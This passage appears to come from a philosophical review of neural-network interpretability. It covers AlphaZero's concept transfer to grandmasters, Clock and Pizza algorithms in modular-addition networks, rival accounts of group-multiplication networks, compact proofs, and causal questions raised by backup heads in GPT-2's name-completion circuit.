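AlphaZero provides the best evidence that such a description may exist, at least in part. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's activations, although nobody had given it those concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

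They treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Each chess position produces a list of activations *z* in a given layer, and a concept is a list *v* of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives a number, *v*·*z*, for how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations, so the search supplies pairs of lines, one that the program prefers and one that it rejects. Schut and colleagues look for a *v* such that

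*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from the rejected one. (They reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Among the lists that satisfy this, they take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero.

The researchers then filter the concepts in two ways. They test whether a concept is teachable by showing examples of it to another AI agent that lacks it and checking that the agent improves. They test whether it is new by comparing the activations that AlphaZero's games produce with those that human games produce, and keep concepts that carry information found only in the activations from AlphaZero's games. They used 17,184 positions to choose which layers to examine, and picked two late layers in which AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than the grandmasters' games did.

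In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The grandmasters tried to solve positions of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then found its moves more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans.

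*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this study, concludes that AlphaZero's additional knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This holds for the concepts that the grandmasters learned. But the researchers had already discarded concepts that the other agent could not learn, so we can't infer from the result how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. They also compared the same four players before and after teaching them, so some of the improvement may come from practice with unusual puzzles.

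The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples rather than a written description. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and they describe the one above only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. A weaker player would be unlikely to find the queen's retreat from that description. So people can learn at least some of what the network learned, even when nobody can state it briefly. But explaining the network through examples works only for people who already know a great deal of chess.

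It remains unclear how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on such concepts. A person who can find its move in a chosen position may still be unable to play like it, and part of its strength comes from the search. One could estimate the concepts' share by removing them from the network's activations and having the altered program play the intact one. If the altered program scored 36%, it would be about 100 points weaker in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength. But if one concept can stand in for another, removing several together might weaken the program much more than removing each alone would suggest. A more direct test would be to build a program from ordinary chess knowledge and the newly taught concepts, give it the same search, and compare its strength with AlphaZero's.

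## Small arithmetic networks: full decompositions and their rivals

AlphaZero is far too large for anyone to rebuild completely from concepts that people understand, but researchers have come much closer with networks that do a very small task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, worked out how it did so, and replaced parts of it with their own formulas. Their work is the best case so far for rejecting the fourth step of the argument from opacity.

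Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. People do the same with 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten ends at one. The network is a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with roughly 225,000 weights. A step called attention passes information between the positions of the input (the two numbers and an equals sign), and a layer of 512 ordinary units processes the result. The network then computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

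Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly learned to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

### Adding by turning

The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency *k*, each number sits 360*k*/113 degrees further around than the one before it, and the network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which give its horizontal and vertical position. It does this for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

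At frequency 14, each step is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. A hundred steps make 12 full turns and leave 140.2 degrees, which is the angle *A* of the number 100. Fifty steps make six full turns and leave 70.1 degrees, the angle *B* of the number 50. The two angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is the angle of 37 on this circle.

The network has only the cosines and sines, not the angles themselves, so it adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

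cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

In the example, cos *A* is −0.768, sin *A* is 0.640, cos *B* is 0.341 and sin *B* is 0.940. The identities give −0.864 and −0.504, the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees.

The network then compares this position with that of every candidate answer. A candidate with angle *C* scores cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) at this frequency, which the network computes using a third identity of the same kind. The correct answer, 37, scores 1, and 38 scores 0.71. But 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees almost complete a full turn, so a small error could make the network output 45.

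The other frequencies prevent this. At frequency 35, for example, 45 lies almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total, and 45 would score about 1.4. Millière and Buckner summarise the method as representing numbers as rotations and composing the rotations.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network's weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were at all strong in the table of values the network assigns to the numbers, and later parts of the network used five of these. They also fitted a formula to the network's scores, of which there are about 1.4 million (113 for each pair of numbers). The formula is a sum of five cosines, each with its own coefficient, and it accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores.

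For 433 of the 512 units, a formula using a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. When the researchers replaced all 433 units' activations with these formulas, accuracy did not change, and the loss, the measure of error used in training, rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss. Removing nearly everything else reduced it by 70%, which suggests that what they removed was mostly noise.

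The five frequencies are this network's counterpart of temperature. They are few, researchers can remove each one separately, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow what they do. Being a neural network therefore doesn't rule out a short, faithful and meaningful redescription, though this one is not exact. It fits the other 79 units less well, and it doesn't explain how units that only replace negative sums with zero can multiply cosines and sines. According to a later paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues, Chun Hei Yip and others partly explained this in 2024 by showing that the units together approximate an integral.

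### Another algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They call this method the Pizza and the earlier one the Clock.

The Pizza places numbers around a circle and uses the midpoint between two of them to find their sum. On a clock face numbered 0 to 11, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. Pairs with another sum have midpoints on another line through the centre. So the network can find the sum by working out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. This only takes averages and absolute values, which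 ordinary units compute easily. The Clock has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, which attention makes possible.

The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

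This weakness also makes it possible to tell the two methods apart. If *w* is the turn for each step, the score of a candidate *c* on one circle is

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. In a network whose attention Zhong and colleagues had fixed at a constant value, the score of the right answer did depend on *a* − *b*, much more than in a standard transformer. With one circle isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Both networks answered every sum correctly, so their answers alone could not show which method each used.

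The two explanations are of different networks, so these results are still consistent with the demand for a single right set of items. But they mean that explaining one network may not explain another that gives the same answers. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a point that depended on their width. Some seemed to use a mixture of the two.

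Whether these are two algorithms or one also depends on how detailed the description is. Both place the numbers on circles and favour the candidate closest to *a* + *b*, but they combine the two positions differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for the task.

Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. Their standard for a circle was strict, so some networks that failed it may have used slightly distorted circles.

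### Two accounts of the same shuffles

Researchers have also disagreed about the same kind of network. The task was to combine two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle with the same effect. The 120 possible shuffles, together with the rule for combining them, form what mathematicians call a group. Addition modulo 113 also defines a group, but the order matters when combining shuffles and doesn't when adding numbers.

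Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to groups in general. A shuffle can be written as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two shuffles' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. On their account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the Clock. A group has several basic sets of such matrices. In the network they examined most closely, two of these sets accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not increase the loss. Networks trained from other starting weights used the same general method with other sets.

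Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, most units check what happens to a particular card. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place *i*, and the second moves the card in place *j* to place 1. If *i* and *j* are the same, the two shuffles together take the card from place 5 to place 1. The unit receives one number from each shuffle:

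| Place (*i* or *j*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first shuffle (*i*) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| From the second shuffle (*j*) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers add up to zero exactly when *i* equals *j*. If *i* is 2 and *j* is 4, they add up to −4, but the unit replaces negative sums with zero, so it outputs zero, as it does for a match. The network therefore needs another unit with the signs reversed. There is one check for each of the 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and together the checks identify the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that take a given card to a given place a coset. Some units use other cosets, for example to track whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps.

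Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and found signs of such groupings in more than 99.2% of the units. Their account also implies that the network should improve if its units turned negative sums into positive ones instead of zero, because a non-match would then never look like a match. When they made this change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of odd and even permutations. They also proved that if a network counts shared cosets, its scores would correlate with the matrices even if it never multiplied them.

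Each team removed parts of such a network and got the results it expected, yet the teams disagreed about what the network computes. Stander and colleagues concluded that even in this simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### Proofs as a test of explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. The paper scores an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the network's proven accuracy is to its actual accuracy.

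Their networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. On average, the 151 networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by one makes the attention it attracts about 3.4 times as strong.

The proofs rely on a program that calculates a lower limit on a network's accuracy from its weights. A proof consists of an argument that this limit never exceeds the true accuracy and a record of the program's run on one network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

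| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| The network's division into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The fuller explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row needs about a four-millionth of the operations. It relies on a mathematical property of this design. If the network is right about certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the original list. The proofs in the last two rows are shorter still because they use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, but the accuracy they prove is lower because this is only approximately true.

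The drop is large because a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects on a score, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 1. But unless we know something about how they combine, we have to allow for them all having the same sign and adding up to 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together. The actual error was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof could no longer guarantee a useful level of accuracy. The alternative was to multiply out the full matrices, which lengthens the proof.

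Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate. If so, part of the reason that a network works has no short description, even when its main algorithm does. But requiring a proof may be too high a standard. A physicist can explain the pressure of a gas by showing that the molecules are extremely unlikely to gather in one corner, without proving that they never will. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could likewise settle for arguments about the typical case.

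A compact proof is a deduction from the weights, like the one that Erasmus and colleagues proposed for the mammogram network. Trying every input is also a valid deduction, but it requires no understanding, and measuring length distinguishes the two. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together, but the method does not measure whether people can follow the proof. At one operation a second, the proofs in the last two rows would take 24 days, and trying every input would take about 4.5 million years. People instead grasp the sentence about attending to the largest number and copying it, and the proof shows how much of the accuracy this sentence can support.

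### The proofs applied to the shuffles

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to compare the accounts of the shuffling networks and also found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Every rearrangement of the four corners of a regular tetrahedron corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. Similarly, every shuffle of five cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In many of the trained networks, each unit's weights correspond to a pair of these points, and each of the 25 ordered pairs has at least one unit.

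On this view, both teams were right about individual units but had not explained how the units work together. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described are the ones that move the points. The cosets that Stander and colleagues described are sets of shuffles that all take a given point to the same place. The new account also explains why networks learn one basic set of matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the second would need at least 100 units instead of 25.

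They trained 100 networks and tried to prove how accurate each one was. With the coset account, the proven accuracy was 0% every time. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it doesn't specify how the units multiply the matrices. The new account gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For about half of the networks, it gave no guarantee. Many of these networks differed from the account, for example because some pairs of points were missing.

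The proofs therefore exposed gaps that the earlier tests had missed. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit, the results still matched the direction the account predicts. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because someone has to turn an informal explanation into a program and may do it badly. The last two rows of the table above use the same explanation, yet a better way of bounding sums doubles the proven accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic in writing the proof for the coset account.

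### How many explanations fit one network?

The dispute about the shuffles ended with an account that includes much of what both sides had found, but rival explanations may not always fit together so well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations by checking every candidate in networks small enough to allow it. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

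Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. The first was to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then work out what its units compute. They found many circuits that made no errors, and several consistent interpretations for a given circuit. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate results in the network. To test a proposed match, researchers copy the relevant activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and check that the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, and both passed every such test, each in more than one place in the network.

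A network built by hand shows how this can happen. Its inputs *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. One unit computes *h*₁ = *x* + *y*, and another computes *h*₂, which is *x* + *y* − 1 with negative values replaced by zero. The output *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. We can read *h*₁ as "at least one input is on" and *h*₂ as "both are on", so the network computes "at least one but not both". But we can also read *h*₁ as on when it is 1 and off when it is 0 or 2. Then *h*₁ already contains the answer, and the rest of the network passes it on.

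In this network, a swap can decide between the two readings. If we run the network with both inputs off but set *h*₁ to 2, its value when both inputs are on, the output is 2, which is closer to on than to off. This agrees with the first reading and contradicts the second. In the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, swaps did not settle which explanation was right. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation faces few tests that it could fail. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, though a larger network also has more places to find a match.

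The second reading of *h*₁ seems wrong even before the swap, because our way of reading the unit performs the computation that we credit to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the mapping between activations and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under assumptions that they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm, so a successful match would tell us nothing about the network. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that with a free enough mapping, any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton.

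The obvious reply is to restrict the mappings, as most researchers already do by allowing only linear ones, which read a feature off as a direction in the space of activations. This excludes the second reading of *h*₁, because no single cut-off puts 1 on one side and both 0 and 2 on the other. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the restriction assumes networks store information linearly. If a network stores a feature another way, a linear mapping will miss it, and once we allow more complicated mappings, we have no principled way to decide how complicated is too complicated.

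The addition network shows that the choice matters. It represents each number as a point on a circle, with the cosine and sine of the number's angle stored as directions. Someone who looked for a single direction along which the activations grow steadily as the number goes from 0 to 112 would not find one, and might conclude that the network doesn't represent numbers at all.

We could instead count the mapping as part of the explanation and prefer the explanation that is shortest overall. A mapping that performed the whole computation itself would then have no advantage, because it would be about as long as the computation it replaced. Compact proofs similarly discourage contrived mappings, which are unlikely to shorten a proof. But two explanations may be equally short, and we would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

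Another reply is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that this is reasonable if an explanation only has to help us predict or control the network. If two accounts of an XOR network make the same predictions about every intervention, an engineer can use either. But the accounts are still rivals, because Méloux and colleagues held fixed what was to be explained. If one account attributes the output to a certain unit and another, equally good, does not, accepting both means we can't say without qualification that the unit was responsible. Researchers have similar disagreements about the features of large language models.

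### Can people understand whatever generalises?

In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi conjectured that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise (to handle cases they were not trained on). They call this explanatory optimism. If they are right, the fourth step of the argument from opacity is false for every network in so far as it generalises, and not only for the addition network.

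The training history of the addition network supports them, because the network became easier to explain as it learned to generalise. Nanda and colleagues found three phases. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Until about pass 9,400, the circles formed, although the network still failed on most unseen pairs. In the last phase, a training rule that favours small weights removed what the network had memorised, and it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly. A description of the network after 1,400 passes would probably have to list thousands of separate sums, while a description of the final network fits on a page.

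There is also a general reason to expect this. The network learned 12,769 answers from about 3,800 examples, so it must have found some regularity that connects them. But a regularity can be short without being easy to understand, as with the system of logic that has only one connective. The group networks' algorithm also has few parts, but following it in full takes mathematics that most people first meet at university, if at all. "Humanly understandable" would then have to mean understandable to somebody with enough training and time.

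The choice of tasks also favours the conjecture. Mathematicians had worked out the theory of waves and groups long before anyone trained these networks, so researchers knew what to look for. Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network. Go and chess programs also generalise, playing well in positions that have never occurred before, but nobody has explained them nearly as fully.

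The most direct evidence against the conjecture is that some networks remain unexplained even on these simple tasks. The transformers with lines or odd curves in place of circles generalised perfectly, as did the shuffling networks for which Wu and colleagues could prove nothing. Training may have stopped at a poorer solution in some of these, since Wu and colleagues found that one group had larger weights and a higher loss than the networks they could explain. A defender of the conjecture can say that somebody will eventually understand the rest, and because the conjecture has no deadline, no failure so far can refute it. It would be easier to test as a claim about the proportion of networks that can be explained. Researchers could choose tasks whose mathematics nobody has worked out, train many networks that generalise, and count how many they can explain well enough to prove a tight bound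 on accuracy.

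## A name-completion circuit in GPT-2: causes that replace one another

Removing any of the five frequencies from the addition network made it much worse at addition, which is good evidence that the network was using them. In language models, researchers have removed the components that seemed to do a task and found that the model still did it almost as well. Either those components did not cause the output, or removing a component is a poor way to test whether it did.

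The best-studied case is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how. They compared only the model's scores for the two names, so their explanation covers why it prefers "Mary" to "John", not why it writes a name at all. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name scored 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

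### Twenty-six attention heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head moves information from earlier words to later ones. At each position, it computes how much weight to give each earlier word, then adds a list of numbers based on those words to a running total. Heads in later layers take this total as input, and the model computes its scores from the final total.

A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and giving the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, in seven groups, that they think do roughly this. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Others detect the repetition using information that a third group copies from each word to the next. Four heads carry the result to the end of the sentence and make the next group attend less to "John". Three "name movers" then attend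 to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, perhaps because this limits the model's loss when it is wrong. The seventh group consists of eight backup heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence, replacing what one head sent directly to the output with what it had sent in the second run. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply when the head was one of the three name movers and rose when it was one of the two negative ones. They then found the four steering heads by patching what each head sent to the name movers, and continued in the same way back towards the input.

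The researchers also found that the name movers give the right name 59% of their attention on average. When they simulated a name mover attending only to a given name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On this account, the model relies on spotting the repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should mislead it. Adding a sentence about Mary having a good day raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

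To remove a head altogether, they used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over sentences that have the same wording but three unrelated names. This deletes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the 26 heads preserved 87% of the preference.

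### The heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the preference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the eight that did so most strongly are called the backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a fall of 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

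Wang and colleagues suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off and so teaches a network to tolerate failures. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often then supported the model's preferred word more strongly. Some late layers of ordinary units, which normally lower that word's score, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

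Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the amount a head had been adding directly to the correct next word's score, minus the amount the score fell when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in late layers, but it varied greatly from word to word. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so that removing the head raised the correct word's score.

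Some of this repair happens without any other component changing what it does. Before computing its scores, the model divides the final activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the remaining activations are scaled up. Suppose the correct word scores 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. If removing the head enlarges the remaining 9.5 by 2%, the score becomes 9.69, and the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at roughly 30%, but warn that the figure is imprecise. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct contribution and in another as a share of the self-repair.

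### Why removal misjudges a cause

Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right name. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2.5 if someone removes A. Nothing else contributes.

| Heads removed | Score | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| A | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

A simple counterfactual test measures how much the score falls when one head is removed. Removing A lowers the score by 0.5 and removing B doesn't lower it, even though the intact network gets its whole score of 3 from A. Removing both heads lowers it by 3, so 2.5 of the score is lost only when both are removed. A researcher who kept only heads whose individual removal lowers the score by at least 1 would discard both, and the resulting explanation would contain no cause of the score.

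Philosophers already knew this problem. In 1973 David Lewis based his analysis of causal dependence on the same kind of counterfactual test, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on networks has inherited both the idea and its difficulties. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together and either would have been enough to break it, the shattering is overdetermined and depends on neither throw alone. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw pre-empts Billy's. The back-up switch, Clouseau's unused belief about the hotel and the backup heads are all cases of pre-emption.

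Mueller is right that simple ablation would find the pre-empting cause and miss only the backup, provided the backup only partly replaces that cause. If B added 3 instead of 2.5 after A's removal, removing A would not change the output, and the test would miss both A and B.

True overdetermination would occur if two heads each supplied 3 and a later unit capped the total at 3, because removing either head alone would leave the total unchanged. Mueller points out that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, and that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up at least partly, so each has a measurable effect.

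Lewis's own solution was to count one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them. But such chains also connect events that we would not call cause and effect. In an example from Ned Hall that Mueller discusses, a hiker sees a rolling boulder, ducks, and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking on the boulder, yet the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects that in many chains in networks, the last event will not depend on the first, because many units feed into each one and information can take many routes. A researcher who traces a circuit link by link therefore cannot assume that its first component affects the output.

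### Holding the backup still

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that handles many such cases, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that it might help decide which component is responsible. In Halpern's 2015 version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, X and the outcome both occurred. Second, changing X while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values prevents the outcome. Third, if X has several parts, no smaller set of those parts meets the first two conditions.

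Let the outcome be that the right name wins, which requires a score above 0. In the intact network, B contributes nothing. If we keep B's contribution at zero and remove A, the score is 0 and the name doesn't win, so A is an actual cause. B's inactivity is not a cause, because changing it could only raise the score. Both conclusions seem right.

Researchers can run this test on a network because they can set any activation to any value. McGrath and colleagues define a component's direct effect as the change in the output when they alter that component and keep all the others at their original values. A's direct effect is 3. Path patching works on a similar principle, which explains why it found the name movers even though removing them had little effect.

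However, holding everything else fixed can hide a head's contribution. The four steering heads act through the name movers, so if we froze the name movers, the steering heads would seem to contribute almost nothing. Halpern's definition lets us choose which variables to freeze, but when we test a single head in GPT-2 small, there are about 10⁴³ possible sets of the other 143 heads to freeze. Researchers need to know roughly how the circuit works before they can choose well.

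The definition also gives a strange result when one component cancels another. Suppose one component adds 3 and a later one subtracts whatever the first added. The total is 0 whether or not the first is present. But if we hold the later one at −3 and remove the first, the total becomes −3, so the definition counts the first as an actual cause of the total being 0. That may be acceptable as a way of listing causes, but it doesn't explain well why the total is 0.

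Under the 2015 version of the definition, two capped heads that overdetermine an outcome are a cause only as a pair. For the earlier unit with all 21 inputs on, each of the 352,716 minimal reasons is also a separate actual cause. The definition correctly implies that the inputs matter, but it doesn't give a short explanation.

### Removing sets, and adding as well as removing

Removing A and B together reveals the full damage of 3, but it is hard to know which sets of heads to try. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and there are eleven name movers and backups in total. Gong and colleagues start from components that researchers have already found. They measure the damage from removing each remaining head, first in the intact model and then with the name movers gone, and rank the heads by the increase. For B, the damage rises from 0 to 2.5. A randomly chosen backup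 head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they instead started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

Mueller recommends adding components as well as removing them. To add a head, one can run the model on a sentence with unrelated names and copy in the head's activation from the original sentence. If two heads are each sufficient, copying in either restores the output, although removing just one from the intact run has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this in terms of logic gates. An OR gate is on if at least one input is on, and an AND gate only if all are. Most methods for finding circuits rely on removal, which misses the inputs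 of OR gates.

In the example, copying in A's activation raises the score by 3, as it should. But copying in B's activation from the intact run does nothing, because B was inactive in that run. So this procedure finds overdetermining causes but misses a pre-empted backup. The omission doesn't matter for explaining what produced this output, but it does for predicting what the model would do after damage or on a sentence where A fails.

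To give every head a share of the credit, one could average the effect of removing it over the possible orders of removal. Removing A has an effect of 0.5 if A goes first and 3 if B is already gone, an average of 1.75. For B the effects are 0 and 2.5, an average of 1.25. The shares add up to 3, as they should, but B gets 1.25 even though it contributed nothing to the output.

### Backup or brake?

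The same loss can also arise if B counteracts A. Suppose that other heads add 2.5, A adds 3, and B subtracts 2.5 only while A is active. Removing A also stops B's subtraction, so the total falls only from 3 to 2.5.

| Heads removed | Score if B is a backup | Score if B is a brake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 5.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 2.5 |

Removing only A cannot distinguish the two cases. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already there. They gradually varied the strength of a signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false, and measured how other components responded. On their account, a component's contribution follows a straight line,

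contribution = *own* + *γλ*

where *λ* is 1 for the intact signal, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If *γ* is negative, the component is a "counterweight", whose contribution rises as the signal weakens. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

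This is good evidence against the idea that a dormant head suddenly switches on. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between reasonably well, whereas a switch would do nothing until the signal had fallen far enough. But a negative *γ* alone does not show whether a head was a brake or a backup. The backup in the table has the same *γ* as the brake, −2.5, but the brake has an *own* of 0, while the backup has an *own* of 2.5 and so contributes 0 when the signal is intact. To tell a backup from a brake, we need to know what the head contributes in the undamaged model.

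GPT-2 probably contains both kinds. The negative name movers lower the correct name's score in the intact model, as brakes do. But four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers before Wang and colleagues removed anything. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also move names in other kinds of text, and start doing so in this task if given the input that the name movers normally receive. That looks more like several heads with the same ability, where the later ones contribute less once an earlier one has moved the name.

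### How faithful is the circuit?

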